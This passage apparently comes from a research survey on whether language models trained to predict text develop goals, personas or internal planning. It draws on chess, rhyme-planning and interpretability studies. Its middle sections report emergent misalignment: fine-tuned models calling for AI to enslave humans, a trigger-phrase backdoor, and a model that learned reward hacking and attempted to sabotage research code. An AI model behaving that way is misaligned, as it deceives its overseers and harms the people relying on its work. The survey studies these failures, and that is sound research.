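Foster and colleagues' results assume that training finds the best-fitting policy available. Gradient descent only moves towards that policy in small steps, and the details of those steps can matter. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches, gives coverage that worsens as sequences get longer. Rescaling each update removes that dependence.

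Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner sees everything the expert uses to make a decision, and the cautious imitator needs a demonstrator who is available on request. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text meets neither condition. Most of its demonstrators wrote years ago, for reasons that their text only partly records.

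## Predicting an agent compared with being one

People's goals influence what they write next, so a network that predicts their text well may contain something that corresponds to those goals. The network need not have those goals itself, just as a biographer can know what a politician wanted without wanting it too. Whether a predictor has aims depends on how it arrives at its predictions, which the imitation objective does not specify.

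### Four ways to predict a letter

Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord to recover a deposit, and a network has to predict the letter word by word.

The network might use only stored patterns, for example that "hearing from you" often follows "I look forward to" and that letters about deposits often set a deadline. Nothing in such a network represents what the tenant wants.

The network might instead represent the tenant's goal as a fact about the tenant. Some internal quantity would then differ between writers who want their money back and writers who only want to complain, and it would change the probabilities of many phrases at once. The goal would play the same role in the prediction as the tenant's age or native language.

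The network might also do the tenant's planning. It works out that this landlord would respond to a threat of legal action but not to an appeal for sympathy, and it gives the threat a high probability because the tenant would probably reach the same conclusion. The network has then searched for effective actions, but the goal of the search came from the context, and it used the result only to make a forecast.

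Finally, the network might have a persistent goal that affects its output whoever it is predicting. This is the only case in which the network has an aim of its own. For example, it might slightly favour tenants in every dispute, in the landlords' replies as well as in the tenants' letters.

A single network could do all four in different contexts. Three changes to the text help to tell them apart.

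| How the network predicts | Change the author | Make the author fail | End the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored patterns | Predictions adapt if the data contains similar text | Familiar kinds of failure appear | The pattern stops |
| Goal as a fact | The predicted aim changes with the author | Failure follows if the context marks the author as inept | The aim disappears |
| Running the planning | The planning serves the new author | The network may find a good plan and still predict a bad one | Planning for that author stops |
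| Persistent goal | The same tilt remains | Authors who serve the goal succeed too often | The tilt carries over, or unwelcome endings are too rare |

"Too often" and "too rare" are relative to the demonstrators. Suppose tenants win half of the recorded disputes and the network's own aim raises their share to 55 per cent. This adds about 0.005 nats of log loss per dispute, too little to notice in an average over a whole dataset. In 400 generated disputes, the change in the tenants' share would be about two standard errors. But testers would have to know that one half is the right figure for the prompts they used, and for invented prompts there is often no record to compare with.

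A tilt is also weak evidence of a goal, because a network that sometimes confuses landlords' letters with tenants' letters would show one too. Blocking one route to the outcome is more informative. If tenants can no longer win by threatening legal action, a mere preference for threatening phrases stops helping them, but a goal-directed process finds another way for them to win.

These tests can't always distinguish a network that represents goals from one that has stored enough patterns, because the two behave the same in familiar contexts. New problems help to separate them, but learned rules of thumb can solve many new problems without search. A network with a persistent goal passes every test if the goal doesn't affect its predictions in the contexts tested, or if the network contains an inner optimizer that predicts well because doing so serves its own objective.

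### Forecasting a chess blunder

Suppose a beginner at chess can take a pawn, but this loses the queen three moves later. In this position, 60 per cent of beginners take the pawn and 25 per cent find the best move. A perfect predictor gives the capture a probability of 60 per cent.

That predictor may well have computed the best move. Beginners usually notice a threat one move away and miss one three moves away, so it helps to work out, as a strong player would, that the capture loses and how far ahead a player must look to see why. Another network could reach the same 60 per cent by copying the beginner's shallow search, which stops before the queen is lost. A third could have learned that beginners take undefended pawns. We can't tell these three apart from the forecast alone, but it is evidence against a persistent goal of playing well, which would push the probability of the capture below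 60 per cent.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how well networks predict the moves of human chess players. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network, called Maia, on 12 million games from each band. Each Maia did best on players rated near its own band, and the best results were about 52 per cent of moves predicted correctly. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, chose the same move as the human only about 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and matched strong players more often than weak ones.

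McIlroy-Young and colleagues adapted Maia from an engine that combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but left out the search because it made the predictions worse. Search is more useful for predicting people who plan well, and it can improve predictions of stronger players. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a search to an imitation-trained network and penalised the search for moving too far from the network's predictions. The combination predicted strong players better than imitation alone in both chess and Go.

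The original Maia needed a separate network for each skill level, so nobody could vary the author's skill within one network. Maia-2, which Tang, Jiao and colleagues published in 2024, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its predictions change with the rating, which is a positive result on the change-of-author test if skill is a fact about the author. These results cover only the networks' predicted moves, so they don't show whether any Maia computes the best move before predicting a worse one.

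### Is predicting a person harder than being one?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting an agent is harder than being one. For example, a web page might list a cryptographic hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and extremely hard to reverse. Whoever made the page started with the text, but a predictor sees the hash first and has to reverse it to predict the text. Similarly, a person making up a nonsense word can choose anything, but a predictor has to guess which word they will choose.

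Human mistakes are another example, since predicting which error someone will make can take a great deal of skill, while making it takes none. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who acts out a person's mistakes without being as prone to them herself. Because predicting humans is a different and harder task than being human, he would be surprised if networks did it by thinking as humans do.

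Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that human intelligence is not an upper limit for prediction, but he rejected most of the argument. Human brains also try to predict what they will sense next, and that task has no upper limit either. He thinks the important question is how a system with limited resources uses them. A loss function may favour guessing random words correctly, but we can infer little from this about what a network will learn, just as we can infer little about people from their wish to predict lottery numbers. Kulveit thinks the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them. On this account, a limited network would predict the beginner by reproducing the beginner's shallow search.

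In the same discussion, Paul Christiano distinguished between a network doing its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say and doing it by predicting what a human would say. An experiment can address this by having the network first predict the outcome of a news story directly, then predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the network's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning.

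Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already found a large effect of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested PaLM, a large model trained only to predict text, on school mathematics problems. It solved about 18 per cent when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and about 57 per cent when they included the intermediate steps. Much of PaLM's ability at these problems therefore depended on writing the kind of steps a person would write. This result does not show how the network produces each step, and Christiano himself doubts that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" describes the process well.

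Some later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted its narrower point, that the objective keeps favouring better prediction beyond the human level, but disputed that a harder task implies a different kind of thinking. The task's difficulty alone doesn't show this, because a network that falls far short of perfect prediction has not solved the hard parts. Christiano illustrates this with a game of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but random guessing wins a third of the time.

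Another participant asked how well a network trained only on human chess games would play, and expected human play to limit it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment, in which a network was trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000. It played at a level of about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. Different weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than any one player's choice. The network therefore outplayed the people it learned from without any goal of winning, although choosing only the most probable move is no longer faithful imitation.

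### Authors as hidden facts

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer the approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. He also claims that these inferred states influence what the model writes next, much as a person's real intentions influence what they write.

He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Authors of type A believe one set of statements, authors of type B believe another, and authors of type O believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author and 36 per cent only with an O author. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the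 fifth token of an article, identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it generated text as an A author would 89 per cent of the time.

He also discusses a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting that unit to an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

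Both networks represent a fact about the author and use it to predict the text, but neither result requires planning. The encyclopedia articles only list things their authors believe, and a general attitude is enough to shape a review. Neither network has a persistent outlook of its own, either. Andreas says that the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intentions, since it does not even keep the same beliefs from one article to the next.

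### Simulators and role-play

Another account separates the network from the characters in its text. A pseudonymous writer, Janus, proposed it in a 2022 essay, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The network, together with the procedure that draws text from it, is the simulator, and the characters are simulacra. The simulator is often compared to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern both a person who wants to go home and a person who wants to stay. A network can likewise simulate people with opposite goals in one conversation, and both goals disappear when the scene ends.

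Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it never settled on one object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think that it similarly keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

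Regenerating replies also helps to distinguish the causes of false statements. If the network is making something up, its answers vary widely between attempts, whereas if it is playing an honest character who has wrong information, it repeats much the same falsehood. A deceptive character may be consistent too, but only with a given listener. Suppose a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer, and one buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, while another knows the reverse. The dealer has to lie to them about different things, so a tester who plays both buyers can expose the deception.

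Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down". The twenty-questions game does not support this general claim, because a network could play without settling on an object and still have a persistent goal unrelated to the game. The claim rests mainly on the fact that training shaped the network only for prediction, but training can leave behind structure that it never rewarded.

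They also limit their account to networks that have not gone through reinforcement learning, which they say may make the simulator harder to distinguish from the character. They take little comfort from the distinction between playing a part and meaning it, because if a chatbot with access to a bank account plays a thief, it takes real money.

In the 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against inferring what kind of mind a system has from its training signal. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic thinks about numbers, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander adds that brains also learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. He argues that next-token prediction describes how a network was trained, and that the network's computations may look nothing like calculating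 which word usually comes next.

*Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point with the transcript of a physics student interviewing a professor. Predicting the professor's next answer well takes some understanding of physics.

Alexander is replying to people who say that a mere predictor cannot really think. His argument also weakens the reassurance that a mere predictor cannot have goals, since evolution rewarded reproduction and produced creatures with many other aims. But the analogy with evolution doesn't show that prediction training produces persistent goals. An animal's genes spread more if the animal acts effectively in the world, whereas log loss on a fixed dataset does not depend on any action the model takes.

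### From many authors to one

A simulated goal behaves more like the network's own goal when it appears in more contexts and is harder to remove by changing the author being simulated. Companies that turn a predictor into an assistant aim for this to some extent, because they want the same helpful character in every conversation.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news, and even conversations between users and assistants, the kind of text they were meant to produce. They were still worse after both kinds of model were trained further on each type of text. This is evidence that the lost ability is hard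 to recover, though longer or different retraining might recover it.

The RLHF models also assigned their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Such differences compound over a sequence. A given run of 20 tokens would recur in about 12 per cent of samples if every token had probability 0.9, but in fewer than one in a thousand if every token had probability 0.7.

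Li and colleagues found such repetition when they generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60 per cent of an RLHF model's replies to a prompt. Some long phrases, which they call anchor spans, recurred word for word and in the same order across replies, with varied text in between. The base model's replies had no such shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models' wording was equally varied overall.

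Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental. An agent that carries out a long plan needs its own later actions to be predictable, while a predictor of other people has to represent the full range of what they might do. However, a model can be predictable without having a goal, for example if it always recites the same poem. Li and colleagues' results show that one way of writing persists across samples, but not that the model has preferences about what happens in the world. The comparison also provides little evidence about imitation alone, since RLHF produced the change.

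Later work confirmed the narrowing and partly explained it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models do better than aligned ones at tasks that need unpredictability, such as generating random numbers or playing games in which a predictable player loses. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured how many plausible continuations a model has at each step and found far fewer after alignment training. But when they started a base model's reply with a typical assistant's opening, such as "Sure", its range of continuations also shrank. This suggests that alignment training partly selects a narrow way of writing that the base model could already produce.

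A network could also come to treat one author as special without RLHF. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical network that learns from human conversations, more and more of which mention the network or consist of its own writing. The network might come to recognise itself as the author of that writing. At first this would be one more useful fact for prediction. But the network helps determine what this author writes next, and if later training data included that text, the network's output would change the record it is trained to predict.

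### Narrow imitation with broad effects

Ordinary imitation on a small dataset can also change the default character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o, which already behaved as a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

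The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, another copy of GPT-4o rated about 20 per cent of the answers as misaligned. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. In a version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50 per cent for some newer models.

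A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, which depended on what the flaw implied about the assistant who wrote it.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning data contained flawed code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code when they contained the trigger, but almost never did otherwise. So the change can extend well beyond code and still depend on a cue in the context, and tests without that cue would probably miss it.

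This is consistent with the guarantee for a perfect imitator, because questions about ruling the world are outside the support of a dataset that contains only programming requests. The network's earlier training determined how it answered those questions.

### Personas as an explanation

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of author, or persona, the network writes as. A calculation shows why flawed code might have this effect. Suppose a malicious assistant inserts a hidden flaw in 90 per cent of its programs and an ordinary one in 5 per cent, and that a reader initially thinks one assistant in 10,000 is malicious. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so after four the odds are about ten to one that the assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for the flaws, an ordinary assistant would supply them too, so the odds would barely change.

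This leaves out an assistant that writes flawed code but is otherwise well-meaning. It explains the flawed programs just as well as the malicious assistant does, so more of them don't change the odds between the two. Training has to favour one of the two for some other reason. The same difficulty arises with the altered demonstrators in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which match the original until some event occurs.

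Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why models fine-tuned on harmful advice become broadly misaligned. They could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment. This broadly harmful character was easier for gradient descent to reach than the narrow habit, because it gave a lower loss for a change of the same size in the network and was more robust to random disturbances.

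Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned. One pattern of activity became stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, so the helpful character had remained easy to recover.

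The effect also occurs without malice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then sometimes answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by calling the telegraph a recent invention. A change in the presumed author could explain these answers, unlike a general tendency towards harmful content.

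Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts to sabotage research code. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways. As with the flawed code that users had asked for, the effects of the conduct depended on what it implied about the model's character.

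"Persona" may still suggest more unity than these models have. On the eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave ordinary answers about 80 per cent of the time. Some of its misaligned answers described seizing power, while others only recommended something dangerous. This looks more like a mixture of authors that now includes more bad ones than like a single agent with a steady plan. By the tests for the tenant's letter, the fine-tuned model has a tilt that persists across topics, but Betley and colleagues' questions do not show that it would find another route to an outcome if the first were blocked.

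Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to assistants in general. They propose that a network first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant. They leave open whether the assistant accounts for all of the network's agency. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral operating system that runs the assistant as a program, and any goals belong to the assistant. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only to serve them.

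Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that the models they studied moved away from the assistant character in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of the models' own nature, but stayed close to it in conversations about programming. A character that changes with the conversation is easier to explain as a simulated agent than as a fixed goal. But a hidden goal could remain constant while the character changes, and if it had no effect on these conversations, the transcripts would look the same with or without it.

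## What researchers have found inside networks trained to predict

A hidden goal could leave a model's transcripts unchanged and still affect the computation that produces them, so some researchers study the computation itself. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for later layers to use. Anyone who has the weights can read these numbers, but it is much harder to tell what they represent.

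Researchers mostly use two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's activations, such as the position of the pieces on a board. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network might not use it. An intervention tests whether the network does. Researchers change the activations while the network runs, either by copying in activations from another input (patching) or by adding a fixed list of numbers to them (steering), and check whether the output changes as expected.

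An experiment in Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrates the difference. They asked language models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. At the end of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four animals the model would introduce. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10 per cent of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

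### Networks that match a known optimum

Nobody can calculate the best possible prediction of human text, but some simple tasks have an exact optimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with the optimum on 14 such tasks. In one of them, a program picks a coin's bias at random and tosses the coin 20 times, and the network predicts each toss after seeing the earlier ones. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best probability for heads after h heads and t tails is

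(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After heads, tails, heads, this is 3/5. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a perfect predictor has to store only the number of heads and the number of tails.

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on the ten prediction tasks using only log loss. The networks' predictions became virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. To find out whether the memory worked like the pair of counts, the researchers trained another network to translate between the two. Counts translated from the memory gave almost the same predictions as the memory itself. Translating the counts into the memory sometimes worked poorly, probably because the memory holds details that the counts leave out. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the memory in different states.

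These networks keep something like a tally and turn it into a probability, which explains their predictions without any search or goal. The closely matching predictions are better evidence of this than the ability to translate the memory, which is weak evidence by itself. In some tasks the memories of untrained networks were about as easy to translate, because a large random network tends to store a distinct trace of everything it has seen.

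The other four tasks were two-armed slot machines, and the researchers trained networks to play them by reinforcement learning. The best possible player sometimes pulls the less familiar arm because what it learns may help it win more later. The trained networks earned almost as much as that player, but this doesn't show that they looked ahead. A table calculated in advance can give the right choice for any record of wins and losses, and the networks may likewise have learned the results of planning without learning to plan.

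Mikulik and colleagues warn that a network matches the optimum only if it can represent the optimum and training reaches it. Partway through training, their networks handled some parts of an episode better than others, and separate runs differed before they all approached the same behaviour.

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, found another difference, this one between gradient descent and the learners it produces. A simple network trained by gradient descent on a single regression problem learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Rabinowitz trained a recurrent network on many such problems, so that it could learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights. This network learned nearly all the patterns in a new problem at the same time. Findings about the order in which gradient descent learns patterns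 may therefore not apply to a trained network that learns from its context.

Prediction is harder when the data comes from a process with hidden states. Suppose a machine moves at random among three states that an observer cannot see, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token. The best predictor tracks the probability of each state, given the tokens so far. These three probabilities add up to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new token moves the point. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tokens from one such process, for which the possible points form a fractal. They reported in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* that a two-dimensional projection of the network's activations closely resembled this fractal.

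The transformer had learned more about the process than which token usually follows which. But its activations represent probabilities of hidden states, which a predictor needs even if it has no preference among those states. The process was also tiny and artificial.

Accurate prediction doesn't always lead to such a faithful model of the process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this without reading activations. They repeatedly fitted a trained network to small artificial datasets and examined how it extrapolated from each one. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits, for instance, should extrapolate in ways that fit Newton's laws. They found that networks could predict sequences accurately without extrapolating as expected. In the board game Othello, a network was worst at distinguishing positions that allowed the same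 next moves.

A network that confuses such positions has a poor basis for long plans. However, the test measures what a network learns easily from a little new data, and a network may contain information that this learning doesn't use.

### Gradient descent within a context

A transformer can learn from its context by running an optimisation procedure, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained transformers to predict the y for a new x, given earlier pairs of numbers or vectors (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on that followed a linear rule. Each sequence had its own rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the pairs.

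One method is to start with a weight w of zero and take a single step of gradient descent on the squared errors, ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². A step of size η makes w equal to ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new x is then

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A simplified version of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions, can calculate exactly this. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ to measure their similarity, then adds up the yᵢ weighted by those similarities. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.2, attention and the gradient step both predict 6. The trained one-layer networks made nearly the same predictions as the gradient step.

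In later work, members of the same group called such procedures mesa-optimization. While it runs, the network reduces an error that measures how well an internal estimate fits numbers in the context. It doesn't compare possible outputs by their effects on the world, and reducing this error gives no reason to expect that it would. The formula can also be described without mentioning optimisation, as a sum of earlier answers in which similar cases count for more. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they don't establish how large language models learn from a prompt.

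### How later tokens shape earlier computation

During training, a predictor's outputs can't change the text that follows. But in a transformer, the computation at each position can help predict later tokens as well as the next one, because attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones. If storing a fact at the tenth token helps the network predict the fiftieth, the loss on the fiftieth token changes the weights so that the network stores it.

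The network's output at the tenth token has no such effect, so training can reward a network for storing information that helps with later predictions, but not for steering the text. In the causal diagram for imitation, earlier activations affect later scores through a path inside the network that bypasses the earlier prediction.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a network's activations might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help later. In breadcrumbs, whatever the network computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. The researchers separated the two using myopic training, which prevents later losses from influencing earlier activations. They found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2, and more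 in larger ones.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced these influences to individual features. A feature here is a direction in the activations that corresponds to some property of the input. For any layer and position, they split the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, into three parts:

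total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from how the activations at a position affect the next prediction, and the pre-cached part from how they affect later predictions. The shared part comes from everything else. The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it isn't useful.

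This explains some of the Othello findings. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on randomly generated games. For features representing squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7 on the paper's scale. The intervals for pre-cached influence (0.6 to 3.1) and shared influence (2.9 to 9.9) were above zero. The network therefore learned these squares, but less well than the squares that affected the next move.

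On a collection of simple children's stories, myopic training raised a tiny language model's loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Pre-caching is clearly valuable, but much of it only records the past and doesn't involve planning or choosing an outcome. In one artificial task, for example, the network has to find which token most often follows the letter A. To do so, it must record at each position whether the previous token was an A, which networks with myopic training never learned to do.

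Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features related to computer code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of this comparison. The features with relatively large effects on later tokens contributed less than others to a separate tool for reading future tokens from the activations. They take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation. Reading a future token from a network therefore does not show that the network prepared for it. The Gemma analysis covers only the finished model, not how its features arose.

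How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the activations of networks trained on sentences from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of networks trained to find paths carried information about tokens much further ahead. This statistical association does not show how the networks used the information.

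### Planning a word before writing it

Hanna and Ameisen count a network as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning).

Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To produce "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. They tested five versions of Qwen-3, a family of open models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always produced "a". Only the largest was right on more than 80 per cent of the sentences that needed "an".

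The researchers found features for "accountant" in the largest model that were active before it chose the article. Switching off such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold in cases where it had failed made it much better. Changing random features had no comparable benefit. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the planning features from influencing other features, which suggests that the plan works through intermediate steps. Smaller models had some of the same features but used them less reliably.

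Imitation training rewards this kind of planning. A person about to write "accountant" writes "an" first, so a network that works out the noun early predicts the article better. When the model generates its own text, its article also influences the noun, so a mechanism that training shaped only to anticipate a writer's plan can carry out a plan.

Poetry requires longer plans. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant made by Anthropic, a first line that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began its next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They could also make the line end in an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a plan for it.

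Here the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so this is evidence of backward as well as forward planning. But the evidence is a few examples from a model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and that model had been trained further after learning to predict text. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same kind of planning in open models.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies, covering 23 base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, the researchers averaged its activations for first lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a first line. In one example, the unsteered model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered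 towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some of the weaker ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion about models from three families. They also found information about the coming rhyme at the line break within a couplet. Replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in all the other models, even a larger one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

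The two studies disagree mainly about what counts as a plan. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. Changing the activations at that word will change the rhyme even in a model that only looks back at the word when it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of process in Qwen-3. Near the end of the second line, certain features became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, from which the model retrieved the sound it needed. If changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model has prepared the rhyme, because the original rhyming word remains unaltered in the context. Maar and colleagues also tried this intervention, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and an older, smaller Gemma model.

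Steering at the line break worked in the base versions of both Gemma models, so the mechanism did not require further training to follow instructions. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a network trained to predict text can prepare a word well before it appears and use that preparation when writing. The evidence covers two models and one kind of task. The 63 per cent figure in Ma and Rui's study comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent.

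The evidence that models shape a whole line to suit its rhyme is weaker. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the final word, and asked the same model to complete each line without seeing the first line. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had made that rhyme more likely. The subject of the poem might account for part of this, since a line about darkness is likely to end in "night" or "light" even without a planned rhyme. But when the researchers steered the models toward a different rhyme, the rhyme the models restored also changed.

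Hanna and Ameisen used a different test, steering Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme while it wrote a line, then checking whether the words in that line made the new rhyme easier to reach. With steering still on, the model reached the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the new ones. They conclude that even the largest model they tested did little backward planning in couplets. It sometimes prepared short phrases, such as "in the night", but only about 10 per cent of their attempts to induce such phrases in ordinary stories met all their criteria.

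Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary prediction training may discourage planning, because the recorded text supplies the right next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. The comparisons so far are mixed. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on simple arithmetic.

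A planned rhyme is a goal in the limited sense that it is a future result that affects the steps leading to it. When the researchers blocked "rabbit", Claude completed the rhyme with a different word, much as a person with a goal might try another method when the first is blocked. But the need to rhyme came from the prompt, and the features involved represent words or sounds that serve other purposes elsewhere. Several candidate rhymes may also have been active at once, so that when the strongest was removed, Claude could use the next strongest without searching for a new one. None of these experiments showed an aim that persisted from one text to another.

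### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

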